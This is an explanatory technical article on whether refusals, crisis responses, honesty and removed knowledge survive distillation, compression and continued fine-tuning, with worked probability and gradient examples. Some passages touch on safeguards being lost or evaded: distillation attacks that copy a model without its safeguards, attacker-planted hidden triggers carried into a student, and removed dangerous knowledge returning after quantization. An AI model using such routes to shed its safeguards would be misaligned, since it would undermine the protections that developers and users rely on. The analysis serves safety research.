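# Keeping alignment properties through distillation, compression and further training on data that never exercises them

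## The problem: keeping behaviour that the training data never shows

Developers rarely release a language model exactly as they first trained it. They train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation), store its weights at lower precision or delete some of them (compression), or train it further on new data (continued training). Most of these steps use text that covers only part of what the model does. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon may go through a step whose data contain only algebra and Python. Nothing in that step rewards the refusal or tests whether the model still refuses afterwards.

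The smallest worked case comes from image recognition. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network (the *teacher*) to recognise handwritten digits, then trained a smaller one (the *student*) to imitate it. The inputs on which the student learns to imitate the teacher are called the *transfer set*. With all ten digits in the transfer set, the student made 74 errors on the test images, compared with 67 for the teacher and 146 for the same small network trained in the ordinary way. When they removed every 3 from the transfer set, the student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. It still recognised about 87% of threes after training on none.

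Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was much too low. The network gives each digit a score, and the bias is a constant in that score that makes the network more or less likely to choose the digit, whatever the image looks like. When Hinton and colleagues raised the bias for 3 by 3.5, total errors fell to 109 and errors on threes to 14, so the student got 98.6% of threes right.

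So a student model can acquire a property from its teacher through data that contain no instance of it. The student can also have the property without showing it, because something as simple as one badly set constant can mask it.

The result is less mysterious once one looks at what the student was copying. The teacher's answer for each image was a full set of ten probabilities, and some of the 2s, 5s and 8s in the transfer set look a little like a 3. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Such numbers are too small to affect training, so they softened them. If z_i is the network's score for digit i, the probability is

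p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. At T = 20, the setting they used for the full set of digits, the one-in-a-million 3 gets half as much probability as the winning answer, and the 7 about a third. The threes were missing from the images, then, but not from the targets. Had the student trained on bare labels, it would only ever have received pressure to score 3 lower.

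Hinton and colleagues, however, chose the bias correction of 3.5 because it gave the best results on the test set, so they had examples of the missing digit and knew to check them. When they cut the transfer set to only 7s and 8s, the student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, and correcting the biases for 7 and 8 reduced this only to 13.2%. In a later reproduction, cybertronai's *MNIST distillation with omitted digit "3"*, the student got 91.88% of threes right before the correction and 97.82% after, against 97.43% for its teacher. Before the correction, the student was more than five points worse than the teacher on threes but only about half a point worse overall (97.83% against 98.39%), so anyone watching only the overall score would have had little reason to investigate.

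### From digits to language models

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and the formula above turns the logits into probabilities. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the logits using numbers called *weights*. The largest model in Google's open Gemma 4 family has 31 billion weights and a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens. Training adjusts the weights to make the wanted tokens more likely. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model, usually on a much smaller and more selective set of data.

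In these terms, a refusal is a pattern in which the model, after certain requests, puts most of its probability on tokens that begin a polite no. Here, a *property* is any stated pattern of this sort in what a model does or does not do, and a dataset *exercises* a property if it contains inputs that call for it. The digit network had a separate output for 3, with its own bias to adjust, but a language model refuses with the same tokens it uses for everything else. This makes a masked property harder to spot and repair.

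### Distillation

Toner (2026), in written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described distillation as using the outputs of a more advanced model to improve a less advanced one. That is the common case, but the teacher need not be larger than the student. The three main methods differ in what the student copies from the teacher.

In the simplest, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on that text. This needs no access to the teacher's internals, and it passes on only the tokens that the teacher happened to produce. The second way resembles the digit experiment: at each position the student tries to match the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for two distributions P and Q is

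D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) log [P(a) / Q(a)]

with the sum running over all tokens a. It is zero when the two agree, and it depends on the order. Suppose that at the start of an answer the teacher puts 98% on a token that opens a refusal and 2% on one that opens compliance, while the student is split evenly. The forward divergence, with the teacher as P, is about 0.60; the reverse, with the student as P, is about 1.27. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain the difference. Forward KL gives weight to the alternatives the teacher supports, and reverse KL penalises the student for probability it spends on tokens the teacher considers unlikely. A student too small to match its teacher exactly will settle on a different compromise depending on which one the developer picks.

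In the third way, *on-policy distillation*, the student produces the text and the teacher only scores it. This lets the student learn what to do after its own mistakes, which the teacher's text does not contain. Developers differ in how much of the teacher's probability distribution they use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model whose larger version has 1.6 trillion weights, describes matching the full distribution, on the ground that estimates requiring less compute are noisy and often make training unstable. In *Motif 3* (2026), the teacher supplies one number per position, the log probability of the token that the student chose. Song and Zheng point out that, with this simpler signal, a token to which the teacher gives high probability but which the student almost never produces gets little direct correction. The opening of a refusal could easily be such a token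 in a student that has stopped refusing.

All three methods minimise an average loss over the contexts that occur in training, so a context that never occurs has no weight. On-policy distillation changes the contexts by letting the student write the answers, but somebody still has to choose the prompts. If no prompt calls for a refusal, the teacher has no refusal to score, and whatever happens to the property is a side effect of learning something else.

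Distillation is now routine. Toner testified that major AI companies regularly use it to make lighter versions of their own best models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) confirms this for frontier laboratories generally. The newer use is to merge specialists. A developer trains separate copies of a model by reinforcement learning, one for mathematics, one for code and so on, then distils them all into a single student. DeepSeek-V4 has more than ten of these teachers, and merging them entirely replaced the previous version's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. Motif 3 has seven teachers, and Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, count more than ten, in two rounds, for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They think the recipe for training a model after its first, general phase has changed more in the last year than in the three before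 it, and they single out this kind of merging as the new element. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) also lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 as models whose developers use on-policy distillation. The practice isn't universal. Lambert and Timbers place MAI-Thinking-1, from June 2026, closer to the older approach built around reinforcement learning.

In these mergers, the teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same *base model* (the same trained weights), according to the Hugging Face article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). That shared origin matters a good deal for which traits the student picks up from the teachers.

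### Compression

*Quantization* means storing each weight with fewer bits. Models normally use 16 bits per weight. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale and rounds each weight to the nearest value on that scale. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), quantization shrinks the 31-billion-weight model from 64 gigabytes to 19.2, and the smallest model from 4.6 gigabytes, which is too large for a phone, to 0.8, which fits. *Pruning* removes weights altogether, either individually or in whole groups such as neurons and layers.

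Many compression methods run a small sample of text, called the *calibration set*, through the model to decide which weights they can safely round or remove. If the sample contains no requests that the model should refuse, the weights that matter only for refusing may look dispensable.

Some developers instead simulate the rounding during training so that the weights can adapt to it, a method called quantization-aware training. Google did this for its published quantized versions of Gemma 4, and DeepSeek did it for the 4-bit weights that make up most of its V4 models. In this method, the training data replace the calibration set. Quantization is therefore now part of how some developers make a model, as well as something users do to it afterwards. Pruned models are harder to count, because a table of derived models on Hugging Face has columns for quantized, fine-tuned, adapter and merged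 versions but not for pruned ones.

### Continued training

Continued training takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward, typically one number for the whole attempt, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* classifies methods by how dense the training signal is and whether the model wrote the text it is trained on. Supervised fine-tuning gives a dense signal on text the model didn't write, reinforcement learning gives a sparse signal on the model's own text, and on-policy distillation gives a dense signal on the model's own text.

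Further training is by far the most common of the three procedures outside the laboratories, at least among published models. For Alibaba's Qwen family, the Hugging Face table lists 28,908 fine-tuned versions and 94,320 adapters (small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed), against 9,564 quantized versions. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report from August 2026 with a slightly higher total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, growing by about 180 to 210 a day. Fortune (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure as over 300,000. The proportions vary between families. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counts eighteen models derived directly from IBM's Granite 3.1, of which thirteen are quantizations and five are fine-tunes. All these counts cover only published files, so we can infer little from them about private fine-tuning or how many people use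 each version.

Continued training can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses earlier abilities or behaviour as it learns something new. The old and new tasks share weights, so a change that helps with the new task can harm an old one, and the training data contains no old examples to counteract this. According to the Hugging Face article, developers turned to merged specialists because skills from one stage of reinforcement learning tend to degrade during the next. GLM-5's developers ended their pipeline with a distillation pass to recover skills that had degraded in earlier stages, which they could do because they were measuring those skills. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, but a mathematics benchmark will not detect that.

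### Why later data seldom call for a refusal

After its first phase of training, on web pages, books and code, a model only continues text. Later training teaches it to answer questions and to decline some of them. In the classic recipe, which Lambert and Timbers date to 2022 and 2023, developers first fine-tune the model on example conversations, then train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then use its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. Developers train the model to refuse at each of these steps. Some example conversations contain a harmful request and a suitable refusal, and the people who compare answers mark down those that comply with such requests. Developers publish few details about this training. The Gemma 4 report lists the kinds of content its models should not produce, including sexual material involving children, instructions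 for dangerous activities, hate speech and harassment, but describes the training against them in one sentence.

Models learn alignment behaviour from particular data, and the people who assemble data for a later step choose it for other purposes. The specialist models behind DeepSeek-V4 cover mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, while those behind Nemotron 3 Ultra cover reasoning, code, mathematics and agent tasks. A company that fine-tunes a model to sort invoices will use invoices. Filtering can also remove chances to teach alignment. Google sensibly filtered unsafe or toxic outputs from Gemma 4's post-training data, but a filter that drops a whole example also removes the request, which could have been used to show a refusal.

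Outsiders who copy a model without permission probably use the most lopsided transfer sets. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, mostly to obtain reasoning, tool use and coding. It argued that models built this way are unlikely to retain Claude's safeguards, and repeated the point in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). The claim is plausible given what the copiers asked for. However, the February announcement reports no test of the resulting models, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the matter, and the digit experiment suggests that what a transfer set omits is not always lost.

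Under what conditions does a property survive distillation, compression or further training on data that never exercise it, and how can someone tell whether it has survived?

The same step may also carry over or remove a trait that nobody wants. A student model can pick up a teacher's quirk from data whose meaning is unrelated to it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Training that weakens refusals might equally weaken a habit of flattery or a hidden trigger that an attacker planted. Hinton and colleagues' student learned to recognise threes because its teacher recognised them well, even though the transfer set contained no threes. Had the teacher systematically mistaken some threes for eights, the student would presumably have learned that error in the same way.

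## Stating the property and counting how often the data exercise it

To test whether a property has survived, a developer needs a claim that specifies the situation, the response it requires, the failure rate the developer will tolerate, and a comparison with the original model. A claim such as "the model is still aligned" is too vague to test.

For example, a broadband company might run a support assistant that must offer crisis help when a message hints that the writer is thinking of suicide. About 1 message in 50,000 does, often in the middle of a complaint about a bill. The company wants to distil the assistant into a cheaper model, using its own support messages as the transfer set. It might specify that when a message contains an explicit or implicit sign that the writer is considering suicide, the reply must give the number of a crisis line and encourage the writer to call. It might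 then claim that the student fails to do this in at most 1% of such messages, and that its failure rate is at most half a percentage point above the teacher's on the same messages.

The situation is probably the hardest part to define. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides to what such conversations look like and what the model should do in them. In another article, OpenAI notes that the signals can be subtle, spread over several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation, so a definition applied to one message at a time will miss some of them.

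Graders must be able to agree on whether a reply contains the required response. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. A tolerance of 1% means little when graders disagree that often. Two people checking whether a reply "gives the number of a crisis line" will nearly always agree, although this is a cruder standard than "responds with care".

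The failure rate can hide very different behaviour. One student might fail on 1% of attempts at every crisis message, while another always fails on one phrasing in a hundred, for instance messages in a particular slang. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, separate these cases by estimating, for each query, the probability p_i that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. They can then report the share of queries on which failure is routine, as well as the chance of at least one failure over a whole deployment:

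1 − Π_i (1 − p_i)

If the company handles a million messages a month, about twenty of them are crises. If each crisis has a 1% chance of being handled wrongly, the chance of at least one failure is 18% in a month and 91% in a year. The company should consider these numbers when it decides what failure rate to tolerate. Checking a rate this low takes hundreds of test prompts.

Without the comparison, nobody can tell whether a failure is a loss or a fault the teacher already had. OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 at 91% on more than a thousand difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so neither figure gives the failure rate for ordinary users, but the difference between them is still informative. The comparison should also go back to the first model in a chain, because five successive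 steps that each lose half a point can all pass when compared only with the step before, even though the total loss is two and a half points.

The claim also needs to be about the model's replies. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) fitted simple classifiers to the internal activations of eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The classifiers still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including models that complied with most of the harmful ones. A claim that the model "still recognises harmful requests" would therefore have passed even as refusals became less frequent.

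### Three kinds of property

Crisis help is a response to a rare situation. The data exercise it only when they include that situation, so a developer can at least try to count the cases.

Honesty is a disposition that shows in many situations. Suppose a customer asks whether a refund has gone through and the assistant cannot see the payment records. An honest reply admits this, while a dishonest one says yes. Neither reply mentions honesty, so a search of the transfer set for "honest" or "lie" would find almost nothing, even though thousands of messages exercise the property. The replies in the set may also be dishonest. If the company's human agents used to reassure customers without checking, a model trained on their replies gets thousands of examples of doing the same. Somebody also has to read the answers, because the definition of "exercised" covers only the inputs.

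*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which studies synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks, reports that a disposition of the model that generated the records can survive a filter that removes the harmful actions. Counting the visible instances of a disposition may therefore be a poor guide to whether the data will teach it.

The third kind is an absence, such as knowledge of how to grow a dangerous pathogen that a developer has trained out of a model. The required response is an inability to answer, even when the user rephrases the question or supplies part of the answer. Refusing is a different property, since a model can refuse to explain something it knows. Testing an absence also takes a third model, the version from before the removal, because a wrong answer is informative only if that version got the question right. Data exercise the absence if they contain questions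 on the subject, but a few textbook pages could do more damage by teaching it again. Removed knowledge can also come back without any data on the subject, for example when someone rounds the weights.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

The definition of "exercised" is harder to apply to prompts near the border between harmful and harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, along with 200 harmful counterparts. The harmless prompts include "What is suicide?" and a question about killing a Python process, which is paired with one about killing a person. A version of Meta's Llama 2 with its original system prompt refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and another 21.6% in part.

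By the definition, the Python question doesn't exercise the property of refusing harmful requests, because it calls for an answer. A model that never refused anything would handle it correctly. Röttger and colleagues tested a model close to that, an unmoderated one from Mistral, which answered nearly all the harmless prompts and complied with even the most unsafe ones. So a transfer set full of questions like the Python one cannot distinguish a student that has kept its refusals from one that has lost them. If the developer states the property in two halves, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the Python question exercises only the second half.

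These look-alikes can still change how a model refuses. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), safety training balanced safety and usefulness better with 248 harmless examples built around phrases that tend to set off refusals than with about 22,000 generic instructions. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained on pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other for advocacy or persuasion. This sharply reduced false refusals, while refusals of the targeted harmful requests stayed high.

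In both studies, however, the model also trained on harmful requests. The broadband company's data may contain only harmless look-alikes, such as "this queue is killing me" followed by an apology for the wait. The effect on the student probably depends on whether it learns to match the teacher's full distribution over next tokens or only the text. If it matches the distribution, it could also learn to give a crisis reply a small probability, much as some 2s carried information about 3s in the digit experiment. If it copies only the text, it trains on many messages that mention death and get an ordinary answer. The company should therefore count look-alikes, but separately from the real cases.

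### How many cases a random sample contains

Let p be the probability that a random message contains the situation, here 1/50,000. A single message lacks it with probability 1 − p. If the messages are independent draws, two messages both lack it with probability (1 − p)², and all n of them with probability

P(no case) = (1 − p)^n

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so this is very close to e^(−np), where np is the average number of cases. A transfer set of 100,000 messages contains two crisis messages on average (np = 2), and the chance that it contains none is e^(−2), about 13.5%. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses the same formula for the chance that a rare word is missing from a batch of generated text.

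| Random messages | Average number of cases | Chance of no case |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 250,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 500,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

An average of two cases per 100,000 messages can mislead, since a set of that size has a 41% chance of containing at most one. Even a set with two cases exercises the property only technically, because the other 99,998 messages dominate the average loss.

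The base rate depends heavily on the product. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, 100,000 messages would include about fifty, and the chance of none would be negligible. The problem is worst for narrow products, where such messages are rarer and developers are less likely to expect them.

Messages in real data also aren't independent, because people in distress often send several. If each crisis conversation contains four such messages and the company samples whole conversations, two expected messages correspond to an average of half a conversation, and the chance that the set contains none rises to e^(−0.5), about 61%. A filter that drops every message mentioning self-harm raises that chance to close to 100%, whatever the size of the set.

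It is also hard to measure p. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms in the company's set, alongside two real cases, so a person has to read what it flags. The company may also have missed rare situations that matter. Good–Turing estimation, which *Forking* (2026) describes in connection with rare text, uses the number of outcomes seen exactly once to estimate the probability of unseen ones. If the company sorts 100,000 messages by type and thirty types occur once, the chance that the next message is of a new type is roughly 30 in 100,000. This shows that the list of types is incomplete, though not which types are missing.

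### Repeated generations

The data are even less likely to exercise the property when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made this problem widely known as *model collapse*. They fine-tuned a small language model on a standard text dataset, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappears first. If an event has a probability below 1/*n*, a sample of *n* examples contains it less than once on average, and a model trained without any examples of it won't produce any for the next model.

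Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how fast this happens in an idealised case where each model reproduces exactly the frequencies in its training data. If an event starts with an average of λ cases per dataset, the probability that it has vanished by round k is

exp(−λ g_k), with g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k)

For the crisis messages, λ = 2. The chance of loss is 13.5% after one round, 28% after two, 39% after three and 54% after five. With λ = 200, the chance would still be negligible after five rounds. Suresh and colleagues accordingly stress that such models forget frequent words slowly, but this gives little reassurance about a property with two examples.

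Averaging over many runs would hide the loss. Riis shows that a rare form's expected frequency stays the same across generations, even though a form that drops to zero never returns if model output replaces all the data. After five rounds of such full replacement, just over half of the runs would contain no crisis messages and the rest would contain about 4.3 on average, so the overall mean would still be two.

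Most later work disputes the assumption of total replacement. Shumailov and colleagues had already found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proved that, under certain assumptions, models trained on accumulating data can avoid collapse even as the real share shrinks towards zero. It also constructed cases outside those assumptions where collapse happens arbitrarily fast. In *Position* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues counted eight definitions of "model collapse" in the literature and argued that the catastrophic versions depend on unrealistic set-ups. They still expect some rare data to disappear, which is the problem that matters for crisis help.

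Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, measured how much real data helps preserve rare words. Le trained chains of simple word-prediction models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation, and tracked the words outside the thousand most frequent. After twelve generations with no fresh text, the training data still contained 20% of the rare words present at the start. With 10%, 30% and 50% fresh text, the figures were 49%, 75% and 86%, and keeping all past data preserved every rare word. A 125-million-weight language model kept 59% after ten generations with no fresh text, compared with the 33% predicted from word frequencies alone. Le attributes the difference to restarting every generation from the pretrained weights. A distilled student that starts from a base model may benefit from its pretrained weights in a similar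 way, but a model can know about crisis lines without offering them to users.

Filtering can undo much of this. When Le kept only the half of the generated text with the highest probability under the language model, rare-word coverage fell to 5%, compared with 57% for a random half. Such a filter would tend to remove a crisis reply among thousands of billing answers, because the reply is unlikely text.

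A stable count is not enough either, because the clearest examples can become rarer within it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators over six rounds on a mixture of real and generated pictures of clothing, with some of the generated pictures deliberately distorted. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The equivalent for the support assistant would be a dataset with the usual number of messages labelled "crisis" but few of the clearest ones.

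If the broadband company made fresh customer messages 10% of each new set, it would add 10,000 of them per round, including an average of 0.2 crisis messages. Crisis messages that had vanished from the data would then reappear in about 18% of rounds. The company should have the original teacher answer the fresh messages, because if the latest student answers them and has stopped offering crisis help, the next student will learn to ignore the hint.

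## Predicting what will move: why training on some inputs changes answers to others

The broadband assistant uses the same weights for every reply, so a training step on bills also changes, to some degree, what it would write to a customer who hints at suicide. A short formula gives the size of the change for a single small step.

### The effect of one training step

Let f(x) be one number that the model computes for an input x, such as the logit of a token that opens a refusal. The *gradient* of f(x), written ∇f(x), lists how fast that number changes as each weight goes up. When a developer trains on an ordinary input a, the training algorithm adds −η · e · ∇f(a) to the weights. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and e is the slope of the loss with respect to f(a), which reflects how far the answer on a is from its target and on which side. To find the effect on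 a rare input r, multiply each weight's movement by the sensitivity of f(r) to that weight, and add up the results:

Δf(r) ≈ −η · e · (∇f(r) · ∇f(a))

The bracket is the *inner product* of the two gradients. It is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, zero when they depend on entirely different weights, and negative when weight changes that raise one answer lower the other.

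*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, uses a version for language models that comes from Ren and Sutherland (2024):

Δ log π(r) ≈ −η · A(r) · K(r, a) · G(a)

where π(r) is the model's set of probabilities for the next token after r.

- G(a) has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. In ordinary next-token training, the entry is the model's probability for that token after a, minus the target probability.
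- K(r, a) contains the gradient inner products, one for every pairing of a token's logit after r with a token's logit after a. With Gemma 4's vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, that makes about 69 billion numbers for a single pair of prompts, so in practice researchers approximate it.
- A(r) turns changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. It subtracts the average change, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

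The formula covers one token at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies it to the first token of the answer, which is usually where a refusal starts.

G(a) is the term that differs most between procedures. In supervised fine-tuning the target is the token in the data, and in distillation it is the teacher's distribution. In both cases, text that the model already predicts well produces a small G(a) and changes the model little, even if the gradients overlap heavily. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a target, and it also reinforces whatever tends to accompany a high reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a toy model whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. Traits that did not affect the reward still rose when they correlated positively with quality, and fell when the correlation was negative.

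### A model with two weights

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is the input x, which never changes during training, so the formula is exact and we can follow a whole training run by hand. Let a = (1, 0) stand for all the ordinary data and r = (0.6, 0.8) for the rare input. Their inner product is 0.6. Suppose a score above 0.5 on r means the behaviour is present.

The first case is continued training. The model starts with weights (0, 1), so it scores 0 on a and 0.8 on r. The developer wants a score of −1 on a. Every step moves the weights along a, so only the first weight changes, and training ends at (−1, 1). The score on r is then −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, and the behaviour is lost. With squared error (halved, so that e is the score minus its target) and a learning rate of 0.1, the behaviour disappears at the seventh step, when the model is only about halfway to its target on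 a.

For distillation, let teacher and student both start at (0, 0). The developer trains the teacher to score 1 on r, which moves it along r to (0.6, 0.8), so it scores 0.6 on a. The student learns to match that score on a alone, which moves it to (0.6, 0) and gives it a score of 0.36 on r. Without ever seeing r, it has picked up more than a third of what the teacher learned, though it still lacks the behaviour by the 0.5 threshold. The student's gain on r is the square of the inner product of r and a, 0.6², so it cannot be negative. This is the basic idea behind explaining subliminal learning by a shared starting point.

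A student that starts elsewhere may gain almost nothing on r. A student at (0.5, −1) scores −0.5 on r. Copying the teacher on a moves it to (0.6, −1), which raises its score only to −0.44. The student then matches the teacher exactly on the transfer set but still differs greatly from it on r.

All three results follow from one rule. Each training step adds a multiple of some training input to the weights, so the total movement must lie in the *span* of those inputs, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Training stops when the model matches the target on every training input. At that point, whatever difference remains between the model's weights and the target weights must be perpendicular to the span, or it would show up as an error on some input. Only one point satisfies both conditions:

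final weights = start + P(target − start)

where P is the projection onto the span, the operation that keeps the part of a vector lying within the span and drops the rest. In the example, P keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It follows that

final score on r = target · Pr + start · (r − Pr)

The target weights determine the answer on the part of r that the training inputs cover, and the starting weights determine it on the rest. For the third case this gives 0.6 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = −0.44, as before.

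In continued training, the model starts with the property, and new targets can damage it through the overlap between ordinary and rare inputs. But a student that starts distillation without the property can acquire it only through that overlap. If the student starts as a base model that has never refused anything, the developer should want the ordinary prompts to have a lot in common with the harmful ones.

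If the training inputs span the whole space, P changes nothing and the student recovers the teacher exactly. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives this for a linear classifier with m weights and a bias, where m + 1 independent inputs are enough and none has to be of the rare kind. In the two-weight model, adding the input (1, 0.1) to the transfer set would be enough. But the student would learn the second direction about 400 times more slowly than the first, because the inputs barely vary along it. A developer who stopped training once the average loss looked flat would get a student much like the one that scored 0.36.

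The rule assumes that only the data moves the weights. Many training recipes also shrink every weight slightly at each step, which is called *weight decay*. If the model again starts at (0, 1) and the target on a is 0, which it already scores, there is no error to correct. But if each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, the second weight falls to 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 37% of its original value after 10,000 steps, and the score on r falls from 0.8 to 0.29. That score drops below 0.5 after about 4,700 steps, while the loss on the ordinary data stays at zero throughout. The size of the effect depends on the settings. In a common implementation, the shrinkage per step is the learning rate times a coefficient, so a gentle fine-tune with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1 would keep 99% of the weight over the same 10,000 steps.

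### Where real networks depart from the linear model

A neural network's gradients depend on its weights, so they change during training, and the overlap between a and r changes with them. The change is largest early in a model's training. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) gives a three-layer example in which pretraining reshapes the features the network computes. Later fine-tuning steps are so small by comparison that the network behaves almost as if its features were fixed.

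Measurements give this some support. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the table of gradient inner products during fine-tuning and found that its overall size changed but its pattern hardly did, keeping a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the initial table. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that in digit recognition, the overlap between two inputs stays relatively stable through training while the error term changes. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) calls this relative stability a looser assumption than the classical theory's, which requires very wide networks and small learning rates to keep the inner products nearly fixed.

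The gradients can differ entirely between models. If a student has half as many weights as its teacher, their weights don't correspond, and two networks of the same shape that start from different random values use their weights differently. The gradients for bills and crises may therefore overlap to a different degree in the student than in the teacher.

Even within one model, the formula can be a poor predictor of the result of a whole training run. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned the open model OLMo-1B separately on 85 tasks. After each, they measured how much worse the model had become at predicting each of about 140,000 documents of the kind it was pretrained on. The correlation between this forgetting and the inner product of the task's and document's gradients was 0.06. Similarity of wording predicted forgetting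 no better, and neither did the inner product of the document's gradient with the actual change in weights, which had a correlation of −0.003. This last result counts most against the linear approximation, because it is based on the actual change in weights and the only assumption is that the document's gradient stays constant during training.

Yet a few simple patterns explained much of the forgetting. Jin and Ren arranged it in a table with a row for each task and a column for each document, then approximated the table with a few patterns. In each pattern, every entry is a number for the task times a number for the document. One pattern accounted for more than half of the variation, and three accounted for about 69%. If one pattern explained everything, the same documents would suffer most whatever the model learned, and tasks would differ only in how much damage they did. More recent and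 capable model families needed more patterns.

This regularity makes it possible to predict forgetting from a small number of measurements. Jin and Ren measured forgetting on 30 documents after training on a new task, then predicted it for the rest using the forgetting seen after earlier tasks. When forgetting meant losing a correct answer, the predictions reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 58, compared with 6 for random guessing. A developer who fine-tunes the same base model for many clients could try the same method, using a record of which behaviours weakened in earlier runs. However, refusals may not behave like web documents, and the method cannot predict the loss of a behaviour that no earlier run tested.

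### How answers to unrelated prompts are tied together

The gradient formula describes how answers are linked through the weights, but one can also look for links in the answers themselves. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) treated several open models as black boxes and built a large table from each. Each row is a prompt, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. The entry is that token's logit, centred so that the logits in each context average zero. A row therefore records the model's next-token predictions when one prompt is followed by many different continuations.

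They took up to 10,000 prompts and as many continuations from text such as Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. They then measured how well a few patterns could reproduce the table. The number of patterns needed is the table's approximate *rank*. When they ordered the patterns by strength, the strength of the i-th fell roughly as i^(−α), with α about 0.54 for OLMo-7B. If α is above ½, then for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of patterns is enough to reproduce the table, however many prompts are added. If α is below ½, the number must grow with the table. Before any training, OLMo-1B had an α of about 0.37, so models learn this structure, and it appeared early in pretraining. Because 0.54 is only just above ½, the fixed number may still be very large.

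Low rank means that one prompt's row is close to a weighted sum of other rows. Golowich and colleagues tested this by generating text. For each of 50 target prompts, they found weights that reproduced its row from the rows of other prompts. They then ran the model only on those other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the logits with the same weights to pick the next token. In the harder version, the other prompts were nonsense, made by shuffling all their tokens together. The resulting next-token distribution was still closer to the model's true one than any of the baselines, which included an earlier training checkpoint and the same model with a shorter context. The continuations generally showed clear signs of information from the target prompt. However, finding the weights required running the model on the target prompt itself, followed by nonsense.

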